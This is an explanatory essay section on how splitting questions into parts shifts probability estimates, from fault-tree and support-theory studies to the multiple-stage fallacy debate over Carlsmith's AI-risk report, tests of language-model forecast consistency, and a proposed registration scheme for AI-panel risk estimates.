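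In a second study, people who saw an incomplete tree also judged starting failures less likely overall. The 1978 paper also reported that dividing a branch in two made its problems seem more important.

Tversky and Koehler's general explanation, in *Support Theory* (1994), is that people judge descriptions of events, and that a more detailed description brings more supporting evidence to mind. In one experiment, a group estimated on average that 58% of deaths were from natural causes, while another group estimated 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, a total of 73%. Spelling out the alternatives to an event makes the event itself seem less likely.

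Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, proposed another mechanism, which they call partition dependence, in which people start by giving every listed category the same probability and then adjust too little. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* gives the example of someone judging whether Sunday will be the hottest day of the week. They may start from one half if they picture two outcomes, or from one seventh if they compare seven days.

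Across five studies, Fox and Clemen found a bias towards equal shares for both separate events and continuous quantities. The bias was weaker in people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that knowledgeable people allowed for missing branches better than others, but still not enough.

Researchers disagree about how much each mechanism contributes. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, mainly blamed the difficulty of thinking of causes that the tree does not name and, to a lesser extent, confusion about which branch a cause belongs to. Fox and Clemen replied that these explanations could not fully account for partition dependence.

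A simple formula shows how a sponsor could use the pull towards equal shares. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, model a judgement as a mixture of the person's evidence and a prior belief in equal shares. If the prior has weight w and there are n categories, then

stated probability of one category = (1 − w) × (probability based on the evidence) + w/n

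Suppose that w is 0.1 and the evidence supports a 5% risk. With two categories, "incident" and "no incident", the stated risk is 9.5%. If the developer splits "no incident" into three harmless outcomes, the stated risk falls to 7%. If a campaign group instead splits "incident" into three kinds, their total rises to 12%. The stated risk changes even though each list covers every possibility.

### The dispute over multi-step risk estimates

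In 2015 the American forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. Even odds at each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance, and he won. One surprise doesn't prove the forecast wrong, but it prompted the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky to write *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. It describes a general error in which someone lists stages, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to get a deceptively small number.

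One of the three causes Yudkowsky identified for the error is that people do not raise the probability of later stages enough after assuming that the earlier ones have happened. The resulting estimate can be far too low. Slovic and colleagues describe a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama that damaged all five emergency cooling systems because nobody had separated their control cables. An analyst who gave each system a 1% chance of failing and treated the failures as independent would have put the chance of losing all five at one in ten billion.

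The other two causes are that people overlook routes to the outcome that skip a stage and that they prefer middling probabilities. According to the wiki page *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, prediction markets later gave Trump about a 75% chance, which implied something like 80% for winning enough delegates and 90% for then getting through the convention. Many people would have found those figures overconfident without seeing the market price. A motivated sceptic, also according to the page, will be tempted to list more stages, and a sponsor that wants a low estimate has the same temptation.

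When assessors avoid extreme probabilities, a chain of steps lowers the estimate if the steps are likely, but it can raise the estimate if they are very unlikely. For a rare harm, if two steps each have a true probability of 1% and an assessor gives 5% for both, the product is 25 times too high.

Yudkowsky's worst example was a blog post that estimated, step by step, the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Its author, jefftk, replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* and agreed that people can misuse the method. The multiplication rule is correct, so critics and defenders disagree about whether people can estimate the probability of each step well enough to use it.

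The best-known use of the method in AI risk is a 2021 report by Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides the route to catastrophe into six premises. Carlsmith gave them probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. *Power-Seeking AI and Existential Risk*, a summary of the report, notes that he raised his estimate to more than 10% a year later.

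Modest changes of mind would be enough to double the figure this way. Raising the first five probabilities to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% gives 10%, and few readers could confidently defend 40% over 46% for a premise.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought Carlsmith's 5% was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he used a three-premise version of the argument from the report's appendix, for which Carlsmith's estimate was also about 5%. Soares gave the premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, and suspected that even this was too low because he had not fully allowed for the multiple-stage fallacy. He also expected some catastrophes to happen without all three premises being true, for instance if someone deployed a dangerous system by accident.

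That exchange is evidence for both sides. A chain gives only the probability of the route it describes, so a reader who takes it for the total risk will underestimate the danger. But the same three steps produced both 5% and 77%, so a chain does not force anyone to a low answer. The steps also helped to locate the disagreement, which two totals alone would not have done. Soares wrote that most of his hope came from AI taking longer to arrive than he expected, and he told Carlsmith, when asked, that he would give much better odds if it arrived after 2070.

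### Do language models contradict themselves?

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models' forecasts obey ten rules of probability. They took questions from prediction markets and news articles, built logically related questions from them and asked each one separately. Their main score measures how much profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the inconsistent forecasts. A forecaster failed a check if the score reached 0.01, which corresponds to giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%.

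The table shows how often OpenAI's o1-mini failed some of the checks.

| Rule | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 58% | 52% |
| Two steps of a chain multiply to the direct answer | 41% | 66% |
| Three steps of a chain multiply to the direct answer | 30% | 54% |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 65% | 57% |
| Averaging over two cases gives the direct answer | 47% | 45% |

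Answers can pass the test and still be inconsistent enough to matter for a rare harm. The answers in the earlier example, 7% for an incident and 97% for no incident, score 0.009 and pass, but a developer could still publish the chance of an incident as either 7% or 3%.

Models with more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate. Failures on the two-step chain correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on market questions and 0.71 on news questions. For the rule about opposites, the correlation was 0.60 on market questions but −0.36 on news questions. Paleka and colleagues tested few forecasters and acknowledge that better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate.

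Paleka and colleagues adjusted one model's forecasts until they nearly obeyed a chosen consistency rule, but found no reliable improvement in accuracy or in consistency with the other rules. A forecaster can pass several of the consistency checks by answering 50% to every question.

Later work had more success. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reconciles conflicting forecasts by examining the reasoning behind them, and reports gains in both consistency and accuracy. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training a small model on forecasting questions also helped. It reduced the model's average violation of the rule for "A and B" by 75%, but increased its average violation of the rule for opposites.

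### Newer models

By 2026 the best models had become much more coherent, at least on short problems that supplied all the evidence. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven models sets of records, such as a machine's inspection log or the track records of several news sources. In separate requests, he asked for the probability of an event, the probability of each possible hidden cause, and the probability of the event given each cause. Averaging the event's probabilities under each cause, weighted by how probable the causes are, should give the same probability as asking about the event directly.

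The average gap between the two figures was 0.08 in log-odds for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5. The small model Claude Haiku 5.5 had the largest average gap, at 0.37. A gap of 0.08 would move a 5% estimate to 5.4%, and a gap of 0.37 would move it to 7.1%. Gaps were close to zero on the simpler problems when the records stated every probability. For claims made up of several linked parts, Haiku's gap averaged 0.38 even with every probability stated, while GPT-6.1 Sol's averaged 0.01. Gaps were widest when the records described such claims only in words like "usually", averaging 0.80 for Haiku and 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Real risk questions are more like these harder problems than the simpler ones. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) tests stock market forecasts and also finds more incoherence where the logical links are richer, even in models that do well on simpler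 tasks.

The gaps between direct and combined answers mostly varied from item to item. On average, Gemini 3.8 Flash's direct answers were slightly lower than its combined ones, and Haiku's were slightly higher. This is encouraging for a mixed panel, because pooling can cancel errors that members do not share. But Potash did not test long chains, or splits chosen to produce a particular answer.

Combining the parts did not generally improve accuracy. Depending on the model, the combined figure was closer to the truth than the direct answer in only 39% to 49% of cases. The gap between the two was more useful as a sign of error. When it exceeded 0.5, the direct answer's error was two to five times as large as when it was below 0.1. Some of this difference is unavoidable, since two answers that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth. Potash kept nearly all the true probabilities between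 10% and 90%, so the results may not hold for rare harms.

### Registering two splits and the direct question

A panel could answer the question directly, as a chain of steps and as a list of routes, in separate requests so that no answer influences another. The registration would fix the wording of every part, specify that the program combines each member's answers before pooling, and name one of the three figures as the headline. Suppose the direct answer is 5%, a six-step chain gives 2.7% and a list of six routes gives 8%. A developer free to choose would publish 2.7%, and a campaign group would publish 8%. Publishing all three would show readers that the structure of the question alone can nearly triple the estimate.

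The direct answer is the best default for the headline because the combined figures were seldom more accurate in Potash's tests. A chain may be better if there are good data on its steps, such as a safeguard's failure rate over thousands of trials. The registration could also set a limit on the gap between the direct and combined figures, perhaps 0.5 in log-odds. If the gap exceeded that limit, a regulator would have to examine the members' reasoning before using any of the figures. For a direct answer of 5%, a combined figure below 3.1% or above 8.0% would trigger this review, as the chain in this example would.

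Asking 13 questions instead of one takes little extra work, but the two splits have to cover the same event. A chain has to contain only conditions that the harm requires, and a list needs a catch-all entry for routes it doesn't name. The fault-tree experiments suggest that the panel may assign too little probability to that entry, so naming the important routes matters more than including a catch-all.

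The three figures can agree closely and still be wrong, because they all come from the same models and the same packet. A developer could also pretest many splits and register two that agree with a low direct answer. To reduce this risk, an independent author could write both splits, or the developer could write one and a critic the other.

Publishing the steps also lets a critic challenge one number without rejecting the whole estimate. In the three-step chain that gives 5%, a critic with evidence that the safeguards fail half the time, rather than a quarter of the time, can change that figure and get 10%.
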